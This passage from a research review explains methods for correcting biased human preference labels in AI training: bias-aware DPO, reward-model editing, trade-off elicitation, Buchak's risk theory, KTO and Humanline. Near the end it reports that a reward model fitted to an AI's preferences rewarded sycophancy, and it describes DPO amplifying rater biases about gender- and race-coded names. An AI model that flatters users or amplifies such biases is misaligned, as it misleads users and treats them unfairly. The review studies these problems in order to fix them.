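where r is an answer's reward and δ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a long answer and a short one are equally good, and a rater has a b of 1 for length. The rater picks the long answer 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO would train the policy to prefer long answers. In BA-DPO, each vote for the long answer starts with a weight of 0.27 and each vote for the short one with a weight of 0.73. Over 100 votes, the two answers therefore get equal total weight (73 × 0.27 and 27 × 0.73 are both about 20), so the policy learns no preference for length.

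But the method has to find b from the votes. Suppose one rater favours long answers by 0.8 and another by 1.2. The votes show that the second rater leans 0.4 further towards length, but not whether length is worthless and both raters are biased, or length is worth 1 and the raters are off by 0.2 in opposite directions. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes reveal the differences between raters' biases but not the average bias. This is a specific case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

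The developer therefore has to decide how much of the shared preference to keep. By default, BA-DPO starts from the original model with every b at 0. In the experiments, most of the shared preference ended up in the bias parameters, so the policy stayed closer to the original model's habits. If the original model was too wordy, the policy would be too. The developer can instead set a target, such as using a feature in half of all answers. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a few judgements from raters known to be unbiased could also determine how much to keep. They call the choice of standard "a normative decision", and say the same about deciding which features count as bias.

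To test the method on a known bias, the researchers signed chatbot answers with first names that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then favoured some names over others. On race, a third of the raters had the opposite preference from the rest, and answers with the favoured names won only about 67% of the comparisons in which nothing else differed. The table shows how often a small Qwen model used the favoured names.

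| | Original model | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coded as women's | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Names coded as Black | 52% | 99% | 61% |

Ordinary DPO thus turned a 67% majority into almost uniform behaviour, as the fixed β did in Horter and colleagues' experiment. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift across the two features and two models. One parameter for the whole group worked about as well as a separate one for each rater, because only the shared part of the bias reaches the policy.

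Ferrara and colleagues found a smaller effect with real labels from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 31,000 judgements by 227 people. DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Removing all of it might not be desirable, since longer answers are sometimes better. After DPO, the model's preferences matched people's labels 13 percentage points more often when one answer was much longer than the other, which suggests that the model was relying on length. BA-DPO cut this gap to between 0 and 2 points.

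Correcting one feature can also make another worse. An older method that penalises length, used at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the general problem that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere. BA-DPO can handle several features at once, but any feature the developer doesn't name stays in the policy.

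A distorted attitude to risk is harder to describe as a single feature than length is. If a developer declared "recommends insurance" as the feature, one bias parameter couldn't correct the raters' errors, because under the 1992 formulas they would pay too much to insure the phone against a 5% risk and too little against a 50% risk.

### Editing the reward model

Developers can also correct a reward model after training it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity varied with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or overlap with the question. They fixed these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values so that style affected the score less. On tests where the better answer has the plainer style, one reward model's accuracy rose from 45.7%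 to 47.6%, while another's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. *SteerRM* (2026), which suppresses style features in a similar way, reports an average gain of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models on such tests. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, instead reweighted the training pairs according to their measured effect on test performance. They gained 14.2 points, but accuracy fell on some safety questions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models can also favour the phrasing of familiar language models, and argues that no single global adjustment can remove this preference because the style is entangled with the content.

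### Training people to fit the learner

All these methods leave the raters' answers as they are and change how the learner uses them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the answers instead. They used the van delivery game in which Knox and colleagues had found that people judge clips more by regret than by summed reward. All participants learned the same scoring rules. The researchers then tried to make people's choices follow either summed reward or regret, and compared each group with a control group.

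| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did choices move towards summed reward? | Did choices move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate one of the two | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught this in the van game, then tested people in a spaceship game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

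The first method is only a proof of concept, because researchers can't display the reward unless they already know it. Teaching doesn't require this, but learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game seems to have tired people out. Those in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. There was also less room for improvement in the spaceship game, because the control group's choices were already close to the regret model.

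In the wording experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a further test, with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped to draw attention to where the van ended up as well as the points it had collected. Instead, the question moved choices significantly towards regret. A developer therefore has to test how a question's wording affects choices.

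The van's scoring rules stayed the same, so people who switched from regret to summed reward were expressing the same goal in a different way. The switch does no harm if the learner interprets their answers correctly. In most of the experiments, the learner inferred a reward that led to good driving more often from their choices than from the control group's.

The exception was the group who had learned to calculate summed reward in the van game. Their choices fitted the learner's assumption much better than the control group's, yet the learner inferred a worse reward, so a better fit between raters and learner doesn't guarantee a better result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to a weakness that Knox and colleagues had identified. Choices based on summed reward are a poor source of information about the reward, because very different rewards can produce the same choices.

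These experiments didn't test attitudes to risk, but a developer could use the same approach to teach raters to calculate average costs. That would fix their answers about the $400 phone, but it could also create a new distortion by leading them to reject sensible insurance. Suppose a policy costs $1,200 a year and covers a 0.2% chance of losing a $400,000 house. The average loss is $800, but most owners could not easily replace the house, so they have good reason to pay the extra $400. Raters who had learned to go by average cost would advise against the policy.

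### Questions that cancel probability weighting

Another approach is to ask questions whose answers don't depend on how people weight probabilities. The simplest ones involve only certain outcomes. For example, raters might say that a bump in the lobby is as bad as a guaranteed delay of 100 seconds. But that answer doesn't show whether a 100-second delay is twice as bad as a 50-second one, and a robot needs this information to average over uncertain outcomes. Questions about gambles can reveal it, but probability weighting distorts people's answers to them.

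Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), solve this with their trade-off method. Suppose the robot has two routes, both affected by a lift that may be broken. The rater doesn't need to know how likely the lift is to be broken.

| | Delay if the lift works | Delay if the lift is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | X seconds | 300 seconds |
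| Route 2 | 0 seconds | 320 seconds |

The researcher varies X until the rater finds the routes equally good, say at 40 seconds. Let D(t) be how bad a delay of t seconds is, and let a and b be the weights that the rater gives to a working and a broken lift. Then

a × D(40) + b × D(300) = a × D(0) + b × D(320)

which rearranges to

a × (D(40) − D(0)) = b × (D(320) − D(300))

The researcher now replaces the 0 in the table with 40 and asks again. If the new answer is 72, then

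a × (D(72) − D(40)) = b × (D(320) − D(300))

The right-hand sides are the same, so the left-hand sides are equal, and a cancels out. Going from 40 to 72 seconds is therefore exactly as bad as going from 0 to 40. A rater who exaggerates the chance of a broken lift would give larger values of X, but the steps would still be equally bad.

If the third answer is 100 seconds, a bump is three steps bad and a 40-second delay is one step bad, so a one-in-three chance of a bump is as bad as a certain 40-second delay. A robot that treated a delay's badness as proportional to its length would have set the figure at 33 seconds.

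Wakker and Deneffe show that the method remains valid under cumulative prospect theory (CPT) if the outcomes are all gains or all losses and keep the same order. Here, that order means the delay with a working lift must always be the shorter one. Using only gains or only losses also makes λ cancel. The weight the rater gives the broken lift can be wrong, as long as it is the same in every question.

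### Would the method work for AI feedback?

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 students and medical residents, who chose between operations without knowing exactly how likely they were to have each of two diseases. The sequence started at 6 years of life, and the 41 people with usable answers gave averages of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years for the next four steps.

Twenty people also answered a more familiar kind of question. They stated what chance of getting their longest lifespan, with 6 years as the other possible outcome, would be as good as getting a lifespan in between for certain. The trade-off answers imply that they would have asked for chances of 25%, 50% and 75% if they had weighted probabilities correctly. On average, they asked for 54%, 70% and 88%. In a similar experiment with money, the averages were 36%, 56% and 79%.

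People therefore looked much more cautious about years of life than about money. But the trade-off answers showed a similar pattern of values for both, so Wakker and Deneffe conclude that the extra caution came from how people treated the risk. A learner that assumed expected utility would have mistaken this caution for a difference in values. The experiment doesn't prove that the trade-off answers were correct, because it had no independent measure of what people valued, and everyone answered the trade-off questions first.

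The method would suit robots fairly well. An engineer could show many raters the two routes with different values of X and find the value at which their choices split evenly, instead of asking each rater to name one. The CPT learner that Tung and colleagues tested had to estimate both people's values and their attitude to risk from the same labels. Trade-off questions could establish the values first, and ordinary questions about risk would then show how people weight probabilities.

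The questions are harder than ordinary comparisons, though, because both options are uncertain. Some people seem to avoid the difficulty by adding the same amount each time, as 16 of Wakker and Deneffe's 81 participants did. Each question also uses the previous answer, so errors accumulate. If the errors are independent and of equal size, the ninth answer is typically three times as far off as the first.

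For chatbots, trade-off questions could help establish how bad a bleeding ulcer is compared with various lengths of knee pain. A reward model that scores whole answers can't use that result directly, but a developer could use it to work out which of two answers is better when both state their risks, and then check whether the reward model scores that answer higher.

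## Should every distortion be removed?

Correcting raters' labels assumes that people who depart from expected utility are making a mistake. Almost anyone would agree that people are mistaken when their choice changes with the wording of the question. Caution about a rare disaster is harder to call a mistake, and some philosophers consider it rational. Some AI researchers deliberately build human distortions into training, though mostly to help models learn, not to give them human attitudes to risk.

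### Choices that people would take back

Some choices leave people worse off whatever happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to make these two decisions together:

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Win $240 | 25% chance of winning $1,000 |
| Second decision | Lose $750 | 75% chance of losing $1,000 |

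Most people (73%) took the safe option in the first decision and the risky one in the second. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair is $10 better in both cases, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, but only 3% chose it.

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call two rules "normatively essential": dominance, which means never choosing an option that is worse in every case, and invariance, which means making the same choice however the options are described. People follow both rules when it is obvious how they apply, and often break them when it isn't. This suggests that people accept the rules but don't always notice when they break them.

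In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule the person had endorsed, the researchers invited them to reconsider. Many people changed their choice to fit the rule. Those original choices were distortions in the strict sense, because the people who made them rejected them on reflection.

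Other people break the rules deliberately. In the experiment in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), about half of the participants fell clearly into one of three groups. Of those participants, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% intentionally broke at least one. The study also found good reason to worry that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method was biased. But surveys can't show which rules people ought to follow. Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that rationality can require a rule even if it doesn't describe how people behave.

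Dominance and invariance also don't require anyone to maximise expected utility. Someone can obey both and still pay more than the average cost to avoid a bad outcome.

### Buchak's defence of caution

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such a person can be fully rational. To utilities and probabilities, Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a third element, which is how much the person cares about what happens in the worse cases compared with the better ones. Her theory is called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that improvement. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, the value is

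u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. In Buchak's example, someone can take a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of doing very well (6) and a 1% chance of doing amazingly well (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so it narrowly beats the stable job. For a cautious person with r(p) = p², its value is

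1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

and the stable job is clearly better. Squaring the probability has a simple interpretation. It values the start-up at the average result someone would get by trying it twice and keeping the worse outcome.

The theory permits the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices that expected utility forbids. Suppose the prizes are Bad, OK and Good. Many people prefer a certain OK to a gamble with an 89% chance of OK, a 10% chance of Good and a 1% chance of Bad. They also prefer a 10% chance of Good to an 11% chance of OK, with Bad otherwise in both cases. Under expected utility, if Bad is worth 0 and OK is worth 1, the first preference requires Good to be worth less than 1.1 and the second requires it to be worth more. If r(p) = p² and Good is worth 2, the theory allows both preferences. The certain OK is then worth 1, compared with 0.99 for the first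 gamble. The 10% chance of Good is worth 0.020, compared with 0.012 for the 11% chance of OK.

A review of Buchak's book, also titled *Risk and Rationality*, lists three possible responses to the paradox: reject expected utility (as Buchak does), call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. For example, getting Bad after turning down a certain OK may involve regret, which makes it worse than Bad alone. In reward learning, redescribing the outcomes would mean adding regret or peace of mind to the reward.

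Expected utility theory can explain some caution about risk, because a person may value the second $1,000 less than the first. But Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin as strong evidence that the theory can't explain all such caution. Under the theory, someone who would always refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large, which is absurd.

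Critics object that people who follow Buchak's theory can make a series of choices that is sure to lose them money. Buchak replies that no argument of this kind shows that only expected utility is rational. In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) agree with her that expected utility rules out reasonable preferences, but they don't think her theory handles risk adequately either.

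### A 20-minute detour

Suppose a robotic wheelchair can take its passenger by a short route with a 1% risk of a sprained wrist, or by a safe detour that adds 20 minutes. On reflection, the passenger considers a sprain as bad as a 10-hour delay, which makes the risk equivalent to an average delay of 6 minutes. The passenger chooses the detour anyway.

By the standard of expected utility, this is a mistake that wastes 14 minutes. Under Buchak's theory, the passenger can know the odds, judge the sprain correctly and still give the worst outcome extra weight without making a mistake. The table shows the longest detour that each of three passengers would accept, assuming that a delay twice as long is twice as bad.

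| Risk of a sprain | Goes by average cost | Buchak's theory, r(p) = p⁴ | 1992 probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10% | 60 minutes | 206 minutes | 102 minutes |
| 50% | 300 minutes | 563 minutes | 272 minutes |

At a 1% risk, the last two passengers behave the same way. At 50%, the passenger with r(p) = p⁴ is still very cautious, while the one with the 1992 weights accepts less than the average cost. This difference doesn't prove that the 1992 pattern is an error, because Buchak's r can be any function that never decreases and runs from 0 to 1, including one that reproduces the 1992 weights. To settle that, the passenger would have to look at the table and say whether they stand by their answers.

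An expected-utility learner infers from the 24-minute limit that a sprain is four times as bad as it is. The wheelchair should use the true figure whether or not the passenger's caution is a mistake. It should combine that figure with the true probabilities if the caution is a mistake, and with the passenger's own r if the caution is part of what the passenger values. Respecting or correcting someone's attitude to risk therefore requires separating it from their view of the harm.

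Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* that rational people may care about "global" properties of an option, such as its worst possible outcome. This argument is most persuasive when someone risks a severe harm only once. For example, a passenger who could be paralysed on a single trip will not experience the average outcome of many trips.

The case for keeping the distortion is less persuasive when the same choice comes up often. Over 1,000 trips, 20-minute detours would add 333 hours, while the short route would cause about 10 sprains, which are as bad as 100 hours of delay. If we apply the passenger's risk weighting, r(p) = p⁴, to all 1,000 trips together, the short route is as bad as about 130 hours of delay. So this passenger would reject the detours as a package, despite accepting them one at a time. A hospital that runs many wheelchairs also faces the whole package. But if every trip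 has a different passenger, only the hospital gets the average outcome, because each passenger takes just one trip.

None of this justifies sensitivity to wording. Suppose the passenger takes the detour when told that 1 in 100 people get hurt, but not when told that 99 in 100 arrive unhurt. At most one of these choices can reflect a settled attitude to risk. The inconsistency shows that there is a distortion, but not which choice to correct.

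### KTO, a training loss inspired by prospect theory

KTO, the training method that Ethayarajh and colleagues based on prospect theory's value function, needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, not a comparison. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average of λ − v over all labelled answers, where

v = λ_good × σ(s × (r − z)) for a good answer

v = λ_bad × σ(s × (z − r)) for a bad answer

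The λ in λ − v is whichever of the two weights applies. The other terms are:

- r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to give this answer than the model it started from. Here r is a measure of change, unlike Buchak's r.
- z is the reference point, the average of r over answers the policy would now give. In practice, KTO estimates it roughly by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.
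- s controls how quickly the logistic function σ levels off. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this number β, but it is not the rationality parameter.

Training lowers the loss by raising r above z for good answers and lowering it below z for bad ones. With s = 0.1 and a weight of 1, a good answer has a loss of 0.50 when r equals z, 0.27 when r is 10 higher and 0.007 when it is 50 higher. The curve is also nearly flat when r is far below z, so a "good" answer to which the policy gives an extremely low probability has little effect on training. This helps if the label is wrong, but it can also prevent the model from learning something difficult.

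| Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|
| Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point | Kept, with z as the reference point |
| Gains and losses matter less as they get larger | Kept, but with a logistic curve, because the original exponent makes training unstable |
| Losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains | Optional, with both weights set to 1 by default |
| People misweight probabilities | Left out |

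So the default version of KTO contains no loss aversion. When the numbers of good and bad answers were unequal, Ethayarajh and colleagues usually got the best results by adjusting the weights so that good answers had equal or slightly greater total weight. They suggest giving bad answers more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic answers. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapted this kind of loss function to robot control, with separate weights for safe and unsafe clips.

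A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 40.0% after training with DPO. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it scored 52.6% with KTO and 44.1% with DPO. Replacing KTO's logistic curve with a straight line cut the reasoning score to 6.1%, and doubling the weight on good answers cut it to 45.3%.

These results show that the shape of the loss matters, but they do not show that it works because it resembles human psychology. The feedback in this test was synthetic, and a curve that ignores extreme examples would help with noisy labels from any source. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves think people almost certainly judge text differently from money.

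A distortion in the training loss is also different from a distortion in the preferences the model learns. KTO applies its curve to changes in an answer's probability, not to a user's dollars or injuries. A KTO-trained chatbot will learn to advise against the needless phone insurance if the labels mark that advice as good, and to recommend the insurance if most raters favour it. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two answers, KTO's default update favours the majority's choice. The method therefore neither adds a human attitude to risk nor removes one already in the labels.

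### Humanline and perceived probabilities

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, put back the probability weighting that KTO leaves out. They assume that people have an impression of how likely a model is to say something, and distort that probability as they would the odds in a money gamble.

Online training, in which a model keeps generating new answers and getting feedback on them, usually works better than offline training on a fixed set of answers. One paper explains this by arguing that a model's own current answers are closer to what people expect from it. The paper also proves that clipping, a standard method for keeping reinforcement learning stable, is a special case of sampling answers according to distorted probabilities.

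Humanline makes two changes to an existing training method:

1. **Syncing.** Every few steps, it replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the standard of comparison moves as the policy improves.
2. **Clipping.** It compares each token's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. If the ratio falls outside a fixed range (0.22 to 4.48 in the main experiments), it limits the ratio before calculating the loss.

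In instruction-following tests against a strong model, online versions of three training methods won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as offline versions. Adding humanline to the offline versions closed the gap, and for one method this took less than a sixth of the time of online training. On maths problems, a small model reached the same accuracy of about 59% while generating new answers 64 times less often. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh says the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used a combination of online and humanline training.

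The results are good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence for the psychological explanation. Most of the improvement came from syncing. Clipping, the part that represents distorted probabilities, closed the rest of the gap. The method also helped with maths, where a program can check the answer and people's perception doesn't affect whether it is right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not extend to text, and they didn't measure how people perceive a model's probabilities.

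As with KTO, the distortion applies to how likely the model is to produce a piece of text, so it doesn't teach a chatbot to overweight a 5% chance that a phone will break.

### Agents that maximise a prospect theory value

Reinforcement learning with a CPT objective does put the distortion into the goal. The agent chooses actions to maximise the CPT value of its total reward over a task, rather than the average total.

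Velez (2026), in *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk*, shows how this changes behaviour. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and 10% of the time a random wind pushes it towards the edge. It loses 1 point for each step and 30 for a fall. An agent trained on average reward took the middle path 57% of the time. An agent with probability weighting but no loss aversion took the safest path 58% of the time, and this rose to 79% when loss aversion (λ) was set to 2.25. The rise is puzzling because every outcome is negative. If the agent measures losses from zero, λ multiplies them all equally and should not change which path it prefers. A larger λ also makes each training update larger, which could explain the difference.

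In another of Velez's grids, the agent trained on average reward always took the safe path, while the CPT agent took the risky path 28% of the time. Velez had set the reference point close to the best result of the risky path, so the safe path counted as a loss. A CPT objective can therefore make an agent more reckless or more cautious, depending on the reference point the designer picks.

The clearest reason to want such an agent is to imitate people, for example to test a self-driving car among simulated drivers. Another is to serve people according to how they experience outcomes. Prashanth and colleagues use the example of traffic control that aims to satisfy travellers. If arriving late upsets travellers more than arriving equally early pleases them, loss aversion belongs in the agent's goal. The argument is weaker for probability weighting, because travellers experience the delay, not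 its probability.

Prashanth and colleagues also suggest that inflating small probabilities can protect against errors in a model of the world. A stock with an estimated 0.1% chance of gaining $10,000 appears to be worth $10 on average, less than a certain $11. If the true chance is 0.2%, the stock is worth $20, and an agent that overweights small chances would be less likely to pass it up. But the agent would do worse if the estimate was already too high.

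These agents can also be unpredictable. Lepel and Barakat prove that the best policy under CPT may have to choose actions at random, which is never necessary when maximising average reward in a standard task of fixed length. A designer who only wants a robot to avoid collisions could instead increase the penalty for collisions, without making the robot unpredictable or more attracted to unlikely gains.

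### Who decides which labels to correct?

Horter and colleagues use an AI judge that reduces the influence of labels that look biased. They recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they do so only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They argue that mental shortcuts help people decide quickly, but a language model doesn't face the same time pressure. Its users may also accept its answers with little questioning, so a bias it learns could spread to them.

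This reply is convincing for errors of logic. Horter and colleagues describe a famous problem in which people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so correcting the answer doesn't override anyone's values.

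The reply is much weaker in the case of the 20-minute detour. Experiments can show that people depart from expected utility theory, but not that they would want someone to correct them. A judge that marked every cautious choice as biased would enforce one side of a philosophical dispute.

Leaving the labels alone isn't neutral either, because the developer still chooses the raters, the wording of the questions and the model that interprets the answers. If a 62% majority favours needless insurance, optimisation can lead the system to recommend it to nearly every user, including those whose attitude to risk matches that of the other 38%. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

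Ignoring raters' labels is also hard to call paternalistic, because raters don't usually bear the consequences of those labels. Ignoring a rater's judgement about what to tell a phone's owner is closer to editing advice than to overruling the owner's own decision, which would be paternalistic. The owner has the strongest claim to decide because they will live with the risk.

Developers can at least make their corrections visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that score answers on a written list of behaviours, with a separate weight for each. One, fitted to an AI model's preferences, gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the principles guiding those preferences discouraged it. The researchers could see this and fit a second version in which the weights for undesirable behaviours had to be zero or negative. Someone still has to decide which behaviours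 are undesirable, but outsiders can read the list and object to it.

For attitudes to risk, a developer could follow Nielsen and Rehbeck and let raters reconsider their labels after seeing the average outcome of each option. A chatbot could show its user the same information and let them choose. Neither approach works for a robot in a lobby, because the person it might bump into is neither its rater nor its user, and nobody has asked them how much risk they accept.
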